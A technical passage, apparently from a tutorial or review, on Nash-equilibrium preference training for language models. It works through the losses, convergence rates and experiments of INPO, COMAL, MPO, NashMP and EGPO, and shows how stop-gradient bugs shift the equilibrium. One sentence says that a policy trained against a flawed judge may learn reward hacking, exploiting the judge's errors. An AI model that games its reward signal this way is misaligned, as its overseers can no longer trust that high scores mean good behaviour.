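This limit is tighter for the learning rate of Online IPO, because plain gradient descent on the raw loss has an effective step of 4/β times the learning rate. The largest stable learning rate in rock-paper-scissors is therefore about 18β². Multiplying the loss by β, as Calandriello and colleagues do, makes the limit proportional to β.

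The growing batches may also be needed only for the proof, although Tiapkin and colleagues maintain that they are not merely technical. In the linearised update, independent noise adds a term proportional to γ² to the squared deviation, as in ordinary stochastic gradient descent. Near the equilibrium, batches of constant size should therefore be enough if the step size shrinks at a suitable rate. Neither argument covers a neural network or a policy that starts far from the equilibrium, and how much regularisation self-play needs in those cases remains an open question.

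### The summarisation experiment

Calandriello and colleagues tested the losses on summarisation. They trained a 3-billion-parameter preference model on the 92,820 comparisons that Munos and colleagues had used, then used it to train 770-million-parameter policies on news articles from the XSum dataset. Each run lasted up to 30,000 steps with batches of 32. They trained three copies of each policy and compared every copy trained with one method against every copy trained with another, using PaLM 2 to judge the results on 2,000 prompts per comparison.

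All the methods generated fresh responses during training, including DPO and SLiC, which replaces the squared error with a hinge loss. RL is the conventional baseline, which uses a reward model. The table gives the average win rate of the method in the first column, with the standard deviation over the nine comparisons in brackets.

| | IPO-MD | DPO | SLiC | Nash-MD-PG | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
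| Online IPO | 51.5% (2.4) | 60.8% (3.8) | 60.8% (2.5) | 62.1% (3.0) | 79.1% (1.2) |
| IPO-MD | | 60.0% (2.8) | 59.4% (2.0) | 60.8% (2.6) | 77.8% (0.4) |

Online IPO and IPO-MD performed about equally and clearly beat the other methods. Mixing in the reference therefore brought no measurable gain at the best settings, although it usually seemed to help in a separate sweep with a lower learning rate. Online versions of IPO and DPO also did much better than versions trained on the fixed dataset. The paper warns that the setting favours online training because the starting model already wrote good summaries.

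The lower variance of the two-response gradient may not explain the 62.1% against Nash-MD-PG, because the comparison also changes the objective. The best penalty weight was 1.0 for both IPO methods and 0.008 for Nash-MD-PG, which also used a lower learning rate. The gradients agree on average only when β is the same and α is zero. A direct test would train Online IPO and self-play with the same β and effective step size.

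Calandriello and colleagues conclude that the two IPO methods are closer to the equilibrium than the others. Win rates against five rivals do not establish this, because suboptimality depends on the opponent that does best against the policy, and each value of β defines a different game. The win rates are also hard to reconcile with β = 1.0. At that value, the equilibrium policy changes the reference policy's odds between any two responses by at most a factor of e, so it can beat the reference at most 73% of the time under the preferences used in training. The trained policy beats an RL-trained model 79% of the time, so it has probably moved much further from the supervised model than the equilibrium allows. The experiment is better evidence that Online IPO is a practical loss than that it converges to the β = 1.0 equilibrium.

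The advantage over DPO may also depend on the setting. Tiapkin and colleagues later compared the two online losses on a 4-billion-parameter model with general instructions, and Online DPO won 52.8% of the comparisons, with a margin of error of 1.7 points.

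## Iterative Nash Policy Optimisation and related methods: the previous policy as an anchor

Online IPO trains on pairs from the current policy, so every gradient step changes both the policy and its opponent. When β is small, the policy can circle the equilibrium unless the steps are also small. In *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) work in rounds instead. At the start of each round, they freeze a copy of the policy, generate pairs of responses from it and have a judge compare each pair. They then fit the next policy to this fixed dataset. Their method, INPO, keeps the penalty for moving away from the reference policy and adds one for moving away from the frozen copy.

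### One step with two anchors

Let π_t be the frozen copy in round t. It is the opponent and also the target policy, and the next policy should be

π_{t+1} = argmax over π of [P(π ≻ π_t) − β KL(π‖π_ref) − β_target KL(π‖π_t)]

Without the last term, this would be the best response to π_t. Zhang and colleagues reject that greedy step as unstable because it can move the policy very far in one round. They derive the update using online mirror descent, which replaces the reference penalty with its linear approximation at π_t and penalises KL(π‖π_t) with weight β + β_target. This gives the same update because the linear approximation equals β KL(π‖π_ref) − β KL(π‖π_t) plus a constant.

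At the maximum, the derivative with respect to π(y) is the same for every response:

P(y ≻ π_t) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − β_target log(π(y)/π_t(y)) = constant

Solving for π(y), with η = 1/(β + β_target), gives

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(ηβ) π_t(y)^(1−ηβ) exp(η P(y ≻ π_t))

This is the online mirror descent update that Munos and colleagues compared with Nash-MD, and η is its learning rate. (Zhang and colleagues write τ for β and use η for the inverse of the η here.)

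### From the step to a squared loss

The normalising constant cancels when we compare two responses. Define

h_t(y, y') = log(π_θ(y)/π_θ(y')) − ηβ log(π_ref(y)/π_ref(y')) − (1 − ηβ) log(π_t(y)/π_t(y'))

The wanted policy satisfies h_t(y, y') = η[P(y ≻ π_t) − P(y' ≻ π_t)] for every pair. Since the ratios between responses determine a distribution, a squared loss on this equation has π_{t+1} as its only minimiser. Its target, however, contains each response's win rate against the whole policy, which takes many comparisons to estimate. INPO uses one verdict per pair. With y_w the winner and y_l the loser, the loss is

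L(θ) = E[(h_t(y_w, y_l) − η/2)²], with both responses drawn from π_t

The two losses differ only by a constant. Expanding the squares gives the same h_t² term in both, and the squared targets do not depend on θ, so only the cross terms, −2 times the expected product of h_t and the target, need comparing. h_t(y, y') has the form u(y) − u(y'). In the term with u(y), the other response is a fresh sample from π_t, so the verdict averages to P(y ≻ π_t). The same holds for u(y') with the roles exchanged. Both losses therefore have the cross term −4η E[u(y)(P(y ≻ π_t) − 1/2)].

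This argument requires two independent draws from π_t because, as with IPO, the distribution that supplies the pairs acts as the opponent.

In the two-response example with β = 0.1 and β_target = 0.2, η is 3.33. Response a wins 70% of its comparisons with b, so the average target for h_t is 0.4 × η/2 = 0.667. The anchors contribute 0.924, which is two thirds of the old logit. The loss is smallest when the new logit equals the sum of these, 1.591, where π(a) = 0.83. The equilibrium logit is 2, and each round removes a third of the remaining distance to it.

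### Constants in place of stop-gradients

The loss needs no stop-gradient. The pairs come from π_t, which does not depend on θ during the round, so the gradient has no score-function term that automatic differentiation would omit. The program can compute the log-probabilities under π_ref and π_t once and store them. Only log π_θ(y_w) − log π_θ(y_l) depends on θ. Unlike the surrogates in earlier sections, L(θ) is also a true objective within a round, so its value falls as the fit improves and its second derivative is correct.

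The first gradient step of a round is an Online IPO step multiplied by ηβ, because the penalty for moving away from a frozen copy of the policy has zero gradient until θ changes.

Refreshing π_t during the round therefore defeats the purpose of the anchor. Suppose a program copies θ into π_t after every gradient step but keeps the round's pairs. The policy and its copy partly cancel, and h_t reduces to ηβ times the difference of the log-ratios to the reference. Training then moves toward π_ref(y) exp(P(y ≻ π_old)/β), where π_old is the policy that generated the pairs. This is the greedy best response that the anchor was meant to prevent, and it remains the target even with a stop-gradient on the copy. If the program also draws new pairs after every step, it is running Online IPO.

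The damage depends on the preferences. In the two-response example, the greedy step reaches the equilibrium. In the cycle of three raters, with a uniform reference and β = 0.05, each greedy round multiplies a small deviation from the equilibrium by 1.92, whereas each round with β_target = 0.1 and a properly frozen copy multiplies it by 0.93.

### Rates of convergence

Zhang and colleagues prove last-iterate convergence for exact updates when the anchor grows heavier over time, with β_target = βt/2:

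KL(π★‖π_T) ≤ 32C²/(β²(T + 1)), where C = max(Bβ, 1)

They assume that every log-ratio to the reference is at most B in absolute value. Exact updates that start from the reference satisfy this with B = 1/β, because each one averages the old log-ratio with P(y ≻ π_t)/β, up to a normalising constant. So C is 1, and the bound is four times the one for Nash-MD, although the opponent is the current policy rather than a mixture. They also show that, with a constant learning rate proportional to 1/√T, the duality gap of the average policy (twice its suboptimality) falls as 1/√T.

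*Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) improves the duality-gap rate to 1/T and reports a linear last-iterate rate, meaning that the error shrinks by a constant factor per step. Its method, ONPO, belongs to a family of optimistic methods, which generally use recent feedback to predict the opponent's next move.

A constant anchor weight can also give a linear rate if it is large enough. *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) starts from magnetic mirror descent, an existing game-solving method whose exact step has the same two KL terms as INPO's. The "magnet" is the reference. If β_target is at least L²/β, where L measures how fast the payoffs change with the opponent, each step multiplies the bound on KL(π★‖π_t) by β_target/(β + β_target). For win probabilities, L is at most 1/2, so β_target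 = 1/(4β) is enough. At β = 0.1, this weight is 2.5 and the bound shrinks by about 4% per step.

In INPO's experiments, Zhang and colleagues set β ≈ 0.0017 and β_target ≈ 0.0033, far below the β_target of 150 that the condition requires at that β. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, yet even the three-rater cycle would need a β_target of about 2.8. These figures assume that each round minimises the loss exactly, which is unlikely in practice. At the experimental weights, the target gap in h_t between winner and loser is 100, and fine-tuning with a peak learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ probably stops far short of that. The small learning rate may therefore limit the policy's movement more than the anchor does.

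### INPO's scores

Zhang and colleagues trained a supervised fine-tuned model based on Llama 3 8B for three rounds, with new prompts in each. They used iterative DPO and SPPO, which estimates win rates for individual responses, as baselines. In AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 questions with its own, with a correction for length. In Arena-Hard, the same judge compares a model's answers to 500 technical problems with those of an early GPT-4.

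| Method | Judge during training | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | None | 16.0% | 10.2% |
| Iterative DPO | Reward model | 28.3% | 24.2% |
| Iterative DPO | Preference model | 28.5% | 29.6% |
| SPPO | Preference model | 32.8% | 29.2% |
| INPO | Reward model | 37.6% | 34.7% |
| INPO | Preference model | 42.6% | 37.8% |

Both comparison models date from 2023, so the scores are now useful mainly for comparing methods. INPO beat SPPO on both benchmarks even when its verdicts came from a reward model, which cannot represent cyclic preferences, so the ability to handle them doesn't explain most of the gain. The margin was smaller when training started from a model that had already been through RLHF, with INPO scoring 41.8% and 42.5% and SPPO scoring 39.2% and 37.9%.

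The proof also assumes independent draws from π_t, but the training responses were selected. For each prompt, the policy generated eight responses, and a tournament of eleven comparisons chose the best and the worst for training. This selection can exaggerate a preference. In the two-response example, if the tournament always put a ahead of b, the target for h_t would be η/2 instead of 0.2η, as though raters preferred a every time.

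Setting β to zero, which leaves the previous policy as the only anchor, lowered the AlpacaEval score from 42.6% to 41.6% and the Arena-Hard score from 37.8% to 36.5%. With the reward model as judge, the scores fell by 2.2 and 1.1 points. Zhang and colleagues call this a clear margin, but the drops are small enough that variation between training runs could account for much of them. Three rounds may also be too few for a policy to drift far from the reference.

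### Adding an anchor or replacing the reference

INPO's extra anchor changes the intermediate policies but not the stopping point, which is still π★, the equilibrium of the regularised game. If the policy stops changing, π_θ equals π_t, so the anchor's penalty disappears while the penalty towards π_ref remains.

Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues (2024), in *COMAL*, object to that destination. They want a policy that wins at least half its comparisons against every other policy, which they call robust alignment. An equilibrium of the unregularised game has this property. The regularised one guarantees only

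P(π★ ≻ π) ≥ 1/2 + β KL(π★‖π_ref) − β KL(π‖π_ref)

so it can lose to an opponent that lies further from the reference. In the three-rater cycle with the uneven reference used earlier and β = 0.1, an opponent that always answers y₃ beats π★ 53% of the time.

COMAL and Magnetic Preference Optimisation (MPO) remove the bias by replacing the reference. They solve the regularised game, make the solution the new reference, and repeat. When this process converges, the policy and the reference are the same, so the penalty is zero and every response with positive probability has the same win rate. In the two-response example at β = 0.1, starting from the uniform reference, the probability of response a is 0.88, 0.98 and 0.998 in the first three solutions and converges to 1.

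| | Fixed reference plus previous policy (INPO) | Reference replaced (COMAL, MPO) |
|---|---|---|
| What stays fixed | π_ref for the whole run | π_ref for one stage |
| Equilibrium reached | Regularised | Unregularised |
| Proved last-iterate rate | 1/T with a growing anchor | Linear within a stage; convergence in the limit across stages |

Liu and colleagues prove that COMAL has last-iterate convergence to an exact equilibrium if each step is computed exactly. Each step maximises a payoff minus the KL divergence from the current policy. They observe that PPO, DPO, IPO and INPO can all be read as ways of approximating this step, so COMAL can wrap an existing training loss with few changes.

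Wang and colleagues prove that each new reference is strictly closer to the set of equilibria than the last. The linear convergence rate they claim holds within each regularised game, not for the whole process. An appendix bounds the duality gap by a term of order 1/√N after N stages, but the proof uses squared Euclidean distance instead of the KL divergence, so it does not establish that rate for the KL-penalised algorithm.

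Whether the unregularised equilibrium is the better goal depends on how much one trusts the judge. Wang and colleagues argue that a regularised equilibrium misrepresents people's preferences. Zhang and colleagues keep the fixed reference to discourage reward hacking, where a policy exploits the judge's errors. Once the reference moves, nothing ties the policy permanently to the supervised model, and a policy that no rival can beat under a flawed judge may have learned to exploit those errors.

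### Experiments with a replaced reference

Liu and colleagues compared COMAL with a range of published algorithms in a game with three responses. Only COMAL's current policy converged to the unregularised equilibrium. This confirms the theory, since algorithms such as INPO are designed to reach a different point. Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen2-1.5B on the UltraFeedback preference dataset for up to 42 iterations. They report win rates above 50% against DPO, iterative IPO and INPO for both the best and the last checkpoints. The long runs test a moving reference better than three rounds would, but outperforming a few other algorithms does not establish robust alignment.

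Wang and colleagues trained Gemma-2B for safety over three rounds of MPO. They scored answers to prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF with a separate cost model, on which lower scores mean safer answers. The supervised model scored 6.37, and the score fell to −3.76, −8.96 and −11.38 after successive rounds. Training without self-play on the same number of prompts reached −4.18. GPT-4o preferred the final model to the supervised one in 79.5% of cases and preferred the supervised one in 9.6%. General ability improved only slightly, with four rounds raising a Llama 3 8B model's average score on the Open LLM Leaderboard from 33.16 to 33.95.

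Keeping the reference fixed gave worse safety results, which Wang and colleagues take as support for the theory. But updating the reference also lets the policy move further from its starting point in the same number of rounds, and that alone could improve the safety results.

Their implementation also differs from the algorithm in the theorem. To save memory, one frozen model serves as both reference and opponent until the next replacement. If each stage ran to its optimum, the policy would become

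π_new(y) ∝ π_old(y) exp(P(y ≻ π_old)/β)

This is mirror descent without a reference penalty, which can cycle, and MPO was designed to prevent that cycling. In the three-rater cycle at β = 0.2, one stage of this method increases a small deviation from the equilibrium by 11%, whereas solving each regularised game properly reduces it by 10%. Three or four rounds are too few to show the difference in a language model.

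A variant that put the KL penalty in the reward instead of the loss did much worse, with a cost of −4.81 after three rounds. This seems to contradict Shah and colleagues, who found that the penalty works better in the reward, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of placement. The variant also used a penalty weight of 0.02 instead of 0.2, and its pseudocode gives every token the whole response's score and then sums those scores over the remaining tokens, which multiplies a penalty in the reward but not one in the loss.

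### Exploration

The convergence theorems for INPO assume exact updates, which take account of every response, but a real run learns only about responses that the policy generates. In *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, Nan, Li and colleagues (2026) construct a game in which this limitation can keep INPO from approaching the equilibrium. If INPO draws n samples in each of T rounds and 4n(T + 1) is at most δ exp(1/(4β)), then with probability at least 1 − δ the duality gap stays above a constant in every round. At β = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the result covers any run with fewer than about 900 million samples. A small penalty allows the equilibrium to favour a response that the reference policy almost never gives, and INPO has no way of seeking it out.

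Their remedy, Exploratory Nash Preference Optimization (ENPO), changes the update in three ways:

- It trains on pairs from all rounds so far, each combining a response from an earlier policy with one from an "explorer". The explorer is chosen to generate responses on which the new policy and some alternative disagree most, relative to how well past data settle the disagreement.
- It estimates every response's win rate against the latest policy. Its pairs are no longer independent draws from that policy, so INPO's single-verdict shortcut does not apply.
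- It adds −α log π_θ(y) to the loss for fresh responses from the previous policy. On average this equals α KL(π_t‖π_θ) plus a constant, so it is another anchor to the previous policy, with the arguments in the opposite order from INPO's.

ENPO's regret, its accumulated shortfall over T rounds, grows roughly as √T with no exponential dependence on 1/β. This bound requires the number of comparisons per round to grow as t³ and assumes a finite set of policies.

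For language models, Nan and colleagues use DENPO, a version that takes less compute because it approximates the explorer without a separate optimisation. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for three rounds with preference labels from a reward model, repeated each run three times and varied the anchor weights. The starting model scored 28.6% on AlpacaEval with GPT-4 Turbo as judge, and 36.4% on Arena-Hard with GPT-4o mini as judge.

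| β | β_target | AlpacaEval, INPO | AlpacaEval, DENPO | Arena-Hard, INPO | Arena-Hard, DENPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0025 | 0.005 | 45.8% | 44.3% | 50.8% | 50.7% |
| 0.0025 | 0.00125 | 44.2% | 45.5% | 48.6% | 53.1% |
| 0.00125 | 0.000625 | 39.6% | 47.5% | 38.7% | 51.4% |
| 0.000625 | 0.0003125 | 26.8% | 47.9% | 17.7% | 55.1% |

INPO performed well at its default weights, and DENPO did no better there. With the weakest anchors, INPO scored below the model it started from, while DENPO reached its best scores. The experiment supports the claim that INPO needs a small step, but it is weaker evidence about exploration. DENPO adds both an anchor and an explorer and also selects its training pairs differently, so the extra anchor alone might explain its stability.

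### Diffusion models

A diffusion model generates an image by removing noise in many small steps, and calculating the exact probability of the finished image takes too much compute. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (Hu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) adapts INPO to such models. Its method, Diff.-NPO, keeps INPO's target policy and weights, with ηβ on the reference policy and 1 − ηβ on the previous policy. For each pair of images, it picks one noise level at random and replaces the log-probabilities with the models' errors in predicting the added noise. A model that predicts the noise in an image more accurately counts as giving that image a higher probability.

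Hu and colleagues also change the loss, replacing the squared error with −log σ(κh_t), where h_t is measured from the preferred image to the rejected one and κ is a scale factor. They present this as a tractable substitute that pushes h_t in the right direction, but it has a different minimum. In the two-response example, INPO's loss is smallest where h_t = 0.2η, and the logistic loss is smallest where κh_t = log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85. If training settles, the previous policy cancels and leaves the condition for Online DPO, which the equilibrium of the preference game does not generally satisfy. Hu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL on human choices between images and report consistent gains over earlier preference methods. Those gains are evidence for training on fresh samples with a lagged anchor, but not for convergence to a Nash equilibrium.

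## Nash Mirror Prox: a surrogate loss with reference and target penalties

In each round, INPO trains the new policy against the frozen policy from the start of the round, so the opponent is one step out of date. When preferences are cyclic, this delay can make training circle the equilibrium. Nash Mirror Prox (NashMP), introduced by Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues in *Accelerating Nash Learning from Human Feedback via Mirror Prox* (May 2025), reduces the delay by taking every step twice and using the first attempt only as an opponent for the second. A later version of the paper is titled *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*. The practical version of NashMP minimises a surrogate loss that penalises divergence from both a fixed reference policy and a moving target policy.

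### Two half-steps from the same anchor

Iteration k starts from the policy π_k, which is also the target policy. The two half-steps are

π_{k+1/2} = argmin over π of [P(π_k ≻ π) + β KL(π‖π_ref) + β_target KL(π‖π_k)]

π_{k+1} = argmin over π of [P(π_{k+1/2} ≻ π) + β KL(π‖π_ref) + β_target KL(π‖π_k)]

The first half-step is the INPO update. The second goes back to π_k and repeats the update with a newer opponent. Tiapkin and colleagues write β_target as β/η and call η the learning rate. (This η is the ratio of the two penalty weights, whereas the η in the INPO formulas was 1/(β + β_target).)

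The design comes from the proximal point method, in which the opponent is the new policy itself:

π_{k+1} = argmin over π of [P(π_{k+1} ≻ π) + β KL(π‖π_ref) + β_target KL(π‖π_k)]

This removes the delay, but π_{k+1} appears on both sides, so each step requires solving a game. Mirror Prox, which Arkadi Nemirovski introduced in 2004, replaces the unknown opponent with a prediction. In NashMP, that prediction is π_{k+1/2}.

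The cycle of three raters shows the effect. With a uniform reference and β = β_target = 0.05, one INPO step multiplies a small deviation from the equilibrium by 1.08, so the policy spirals outwards. One NashMP iteration multiplies it by 0.64, and an exact proximal step by 0.36. A NashMP iteration needs two sets of win rates, so a fairer comparison is with two INPO steps. With β_target = 0.5, the factors are:

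| β | Two INPO steps | One NashMP iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.857 | 0.893 |
| 0.01 | 0.997 | 0.963 |
| 0.001 | 1.033 | 0.980 |

The prediction is worthwhile when β is small, but slightly wasteful when the reference penalty is strong enough to control the rotation by itself.

### The linear rate

For exact updates that start from the reference, with β ≤ 1/2 and η ≤ 2β, Tiapkin and colleagues prove that

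KL(π★‖π_K) ≤ (1 + η)^(−K)/(2β)

At β = 0.1 and η = 0.2, the bound starts at 5 and shrinks by a sixth each iteration, so it falls below 0.01 after 35 iterations. The Nash-MD bound takes about 80,000 steps to reach 0.01.

The condition η ≤ 2β means β_target must be at least 1/2, whatever β is. The corresponding condition for Magnetic Preference Optimization was β_target ≥ 1/(4β), a lower bound that grows without limit as β approaches 0.

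The proof uses the fact that each half-step minimises a function with a known curvature. Any other policy μ has a cost at least (β + β_target) KL(μ‖minimiser) higher than the minimum. Tiapkin and colleagues apply this inequality to the first half-step with μ = π_{k+1} and to the second with μ = π★, then add the two. The penalties on π_{k+1} cancel. The part that could slow convergence is a product of two changes, from π_k to π_{k+1/2} and from π_{k+1/2} to π_{k+1}. By Pinsker's inequality, this product is at most half the sum of the two corresponding KL divergences. The curvature terms contain the same divergences with a minus sign, and they are large enough to absorb the product when β_target ≥ 1/2. This leaves

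(1 + η) KL(π★‖π_{k+1}) ≤ KL(π★‖π_k)

The factor 1/(2β) in the theorem is the limit on KL(π★‖π_ref) noted earlier with the Nash-MD bound.

The paper also bounds the suboptimality of π_{K+1/2} and the largest error in any log-probability, up to a common additive constant. The logarithm of the suboptimality bound falls about half as fast. None of these rates depends on the number of responses Y. For the game without a reference penalty, NashMP starts from a uniform reference and reaches suboptimality ε in a number of iterations proportional to log(Y)/ε, up to logarithmic factors. For text, log(Y) grows in proportion to response length.

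The guarantee is considerably weaker when the half-steps are inexact. If every log-probability is within ε̄ of its exact value, again up to a common constant, the final suboptimality is at most 4√ε̄/β. Guaranteeing a suboptimality of at most 0.01 at β = 0.1 requires log-probabilities accurate to about 6 × 10⁻⁸ for every possible response. Policy gradients can reach any such accuracy for a table of logits, given large enough batches, but this does not show that they can for a neural network.

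### EGPO takes the same steps in logits

Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, developed a similar method at about the same time. ("Extragradient" is another name for the idea behind Mirror Prox.) They give the policy one logit per response and update the vector of logits with step size s:

θ_{t+1/2} = (1 − sβ)θ_t + sβθ_ref + s Pπ_t

θ_{t+1} = (1 − sβ)θ_t + sβθ_ref + s Pπ_{t+1/2}

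Here Pπ is the vector of each response's probability of beating π. If s = 1/(β + β_target), these are the NashMP half-steps with the policy's probabilities written as logits, so the two papers analyse the same algorithm when updates are exact.

The EGPO and NashMP theorems differ in how large a step they allow. Zhou and colleagues prove that KL(π★‖π_t) shrinks by a factor of 1 − sβ per iteration if s ≤ 1/(β + 2Y + 1). In NashMP's notation, this factor is β_target/(β + β_target), the same as in the NashMP theorem, but the EGPO theorem requires β_target ≥ 2Y + 1 instead of β_target ≥ 1/2. With 100 responses and β = 0.01, halving the bound takes about 13,900 iterations under the EGPO theorem and 35 under the NashMP theorem. The dependence on Y that Tiapkin and colleagues list as a drawback of EGPO therefore comes from its proof, not its updates.

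Zhou and colleagues also allow each entry of Pπ to have independent noise with variance parameter σ². The convergence factor stays the same, but the bound on KL(π★‖π_T) gains a constant 4σ² log(3Y)/β. With 100 responses and β = 0.01, reducing this constant to 0.1 takes about 5,700 comparisons for each response in each half-step. In the later version of their paper, Tiapkin and colleagues argue that a noise term like this implicitly requires growing batches.

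The larger obstacle to using EGPO on text is that it samples response pairs uniformly, as noted earlier. Zhou and colleagues compare both responses in a pair with a third one from the frozen opponent. Uniform sampling makes the gradient of the squared loss equal to (4/Y)(θ − θ_ref − Pμ/β), up to a constant added to every logit. A learning rate of sβY/4 then reproduces the exact step, so each half-step needs only one gradient step instead of an inner training loop. In their language model experiments, they instead sample responses from the current policy at temperature 2, restricted to the ten most likely tokens at each position, so the algorithm they test differs from the one the theorem covers.

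Zhou and colleagues trained Gemma-2-2B models on safety prompts for ten epochs. EGPO's two best checkpoints won 56% to 58% of comparisons with Online IPO, 53% to 56% with a squared-loss version of Nash-MD, and 51% to 53% with Magnetic Preference Optimization. They used the same preference model to provide the training signal, choose the checkpoints and judge the comparisons, so the results show how well each method optimised for that model's preferences, including its errors.

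### The loss as printed

Solving two optimisation problems per iteration is impractical for a language model. Tiapkin and colleagues instead take single gradient steps against the current policy, and compute the target's parameters as an exponential moving average of the current policy's, with update rate κ. They reason that about 1/κ gradient steps then approximate one proximal step. The practical algorithm has no half-step opponent, so it is self-play with penalties towards both the reference and the target.

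A poster by Tiapkin and colleagues prints the loss for this algorithm as

L(θ) = E[P(y ≻ y') + β log(π_θ(y)/π_ref(y)) + β_target log(π_θ(y)/π_target(y))], with y, y' ∼ π_θ

Minimising this expression does not train the policy to win. If both responses depend on θ, the preference term averages 1/2 and only the penalties have a gradient, so training returns the policy to the reference. If y' comes from a frozen opponent, the preference term's gradient has the wrong sign, and minimising it trains the policy to lose. In the two-response example at β = 0.1, training would then end with π(a) = 0.12 instead of 0.88. Automatic differentiation of the expression on samples gives (β + β_target)∇log π_θ(y), the same zero-mean noise as using k1 in the loss.

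The half-steps contain P(π_k ≻ π), in which the opponent comes first. The matching loss is

L(θ) = E[P(y' ≻ y) + β log(π_θ(y)/π_ref(y)) + β_target log(π_θ(y)/π_target(y))], with y ∼ π_θ and y' ∼ sg(π_θ)

where the expectation depends on θ through y as well as through the log-ratios. The poster describes the policy as playing against the target, but the target supplies no response and enters only through its penalty.

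The paper's gradient estimator and pseudocode have the right sign, so the mistake is confined to the displayed loss.

### The surrogate, term by term

The appendix gives the loss that the experiments used. For each prompt, the current policy generates two responses at temperature 1, and a judge returns P(y ≻ y'). The preference term is

sg(1/2 − P(y ≻ y')) · (log π_θ(y) − log π_θ(y'))

If y is the better response, the weight is negative, so minimising the term raises log π_θ(y) and lowers log π_θ(y'). If the judge has no preference, the weight is zero. A single win or loss can replace the probability.

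Each response then adds a penalty term. For y it is

sg(β log(π_θ(y)/π_ref(y)) + β_target log(π_θ(y)/π_target(y))) · log π_θ(y)

and the term for y' has the same form. These are the sg(k1) · log π_θ surrogates from the section on KL penalties, one for each anchor. The log-probabilities are sums over all the tokens of a response, so the penalties have the gradient for whole responses and not the partial token-level one.

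To find the average gradient, let s(y) = ∇log π_θ(y). The preference term contributes E[(1/2 − P(y ≻ y'))(s(y) − s(y'))]. As with Online IPO, exchanging the two responses shows that both halves have the same average, so the total is −2∇P(π_θ ≻ sg(π_θ)). Each of the two penalty terms contributes β∇KL(π_θ‖π_ref) + β_target∇KL(π_θ‖π_target). The sum is

−2∇[P(π_θ ≻ sg(π_θ)) − β KL(π_θ‖π_ref) − β_target KL(π_θ‖π_target)]

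The factor of 2 comes from using both responses as samples from the policy. It multiplies all three terms equally, so it acts like doubling the learning rate and leaves the objective unchanged. If a program used both responses in the preference term but penalised only y, the effective β and β_target would be half their intended values.

The two-response example confirms the result. As before, π(a) = 0.8, the reference is uniform and β = 0.1. Suppose also that β_target = 0.2 and the target, which lags behind the policy, gives a probability 0.78. The derivatives for each pair are:

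| y, y' | Probability | Preference term | Reference penalty | Target penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, a | 0.64 | 0 | 0.0188 | 0.0020 | 0.0208 |
| a, b | 0.16 | −0.2 | 0.0827 | 0.0163 | −0.1010 |
| b, a | 0.16 | −0.2 | 0.0827 | 0.0163 | −0.1010 |
| b, b | 0.04 | 0 | 0.1466 | 0.0305 | 0.1771 |
| Average | | −0.0640 | 0.0444 | 0.0077 | −0.0119 |

The objective's exact gradient is 0.032 − 0.0222 − 0.0039 = 0.0060, and the average of the surrogate is −2 times this.

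Pairs of identical responses contribute nothing to the preference term but still contribute to the penalties. Because the penalty weights have no baseline, these contributions add avoidable noise. Online IPO in effect subtracts the other response's log-ratio from each weight. Doing the same here would keep the average at −0.0119 and reduce the standard deviation for one pair from 0.068 to 0.017.

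### What each missing stop-gradient does

The loss has stop-gradients on three quantities, and some of these stop-gradients matter more than others. The preference weight comes from a separate judge, so it doesn't depend on θ even without a stop-gradient. It would depend on θ only if the judge shared parameters with the policy.

The reference log-ratio does depend on θ. Leaving it unfrozen adds the entropy bonus of weight β described earlier, which doubles the penalty gradient when the reference is uniform. In general, it also changes the effective reference. If self-play settles, it settles where

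π(y) ∝ √π_ref(y) · exp(P(y ≻ π)/(2β))

so the preferences count for half as much and the reference is flattened. A response that the reference makes a million times less likely than another becomes only a thousand times less likely in the flattened version. For a language model, that shifts probability towards incoherent text.

An unfrozen target log-ratio adds an entropy bonus of weight β_target. This is a more serious error, because the correct target penalty vanishes once the policy stops moving and the target catches up, but the entropy bonus remains. Training then settles where

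π(y) ∝ [π_ref(y)^β exp(P(y ≻ π))]^(1/(β + β_target))

In the language-model experiments below, β_target is ten times β, so the exponent on the reference would fall from 1 to 1/11. The bonus would be large even though β_target is only 0.001. If responses had 256 tokens with one nat of entropy per token, the bonus would be about 0.26, while a policy can gain at most 0.5 over an even score.

The opposite mistake is to also freeze the log π_θ outside the brackets in the penalty terms. Both penalties then have no gradient, but training still runs because the preference term has one.

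The target can also fail when the stop-gradients are correct. If the code makes the target a second name for the model instead of a copy of its parameters, the target always equals the policy, so the log-ratio between them is always zero. Setting κ = 1 in the published pseudocode has the same effect. Both leave the equilibrium unchanged but remove the extra stability that the target provides.

The table shows what these mistakes do in the two-response example. The last column is the probability of a where training settles.

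| Version of the loss | Average gradient | Final π(a) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | −0.0119 | 0.88 |
| Reference log-ratio not frozen | 0.0324 | 0.73 |
| Target log-ratio not frozen | 0.0768 | 0.66 |
| Neither log-ratio frozen | 0.1212 | 0.62 |
| Penalties fully frozen | −0.0640 | 1 |
| Target is the policy itself | −0.0196 | 0.88 |
| Only y penalised | −0.0380 | 0.98 |

Leaving out the stop-gradient on either log-ratio reverses the direction of this update. None of these mistakes raises an error, and the first three don't change the printed loss for a given batch, because a stop-gradient affects only derivatives.

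### A test by enumeration

A small response set makes these mistakes easy to catch, because a program can sum over every pair instead of sampling:

1. Choose four or five responses and give the policy, the reference and the target different random logits. Fill in a preference matrix at random, subject to P(y ≻ y') + P(y' ≻ y) = 1.
2. Compute the objective P(π_θ ≻ sg(π_θ)) − β KL(π_θ‖π_ref) − β_target KL(π_θ‖π_target) by exact summation, and differentiate it.
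3. Evaluate the training program's own loss function on every ordered pair, weight each value by sg(π_θ(y)π_θ(y')), add them up and differentiate. The result should equal −2 times the gradient from step 2, up to rounding error.

The pair probabilities in step 3 need a stop-gradient because ordinary sampling discards their derivatives. Without the stop-gradient, the correct surrogate fails the test, and its gradient in the example would be −0.0194 instead of −0.0119.

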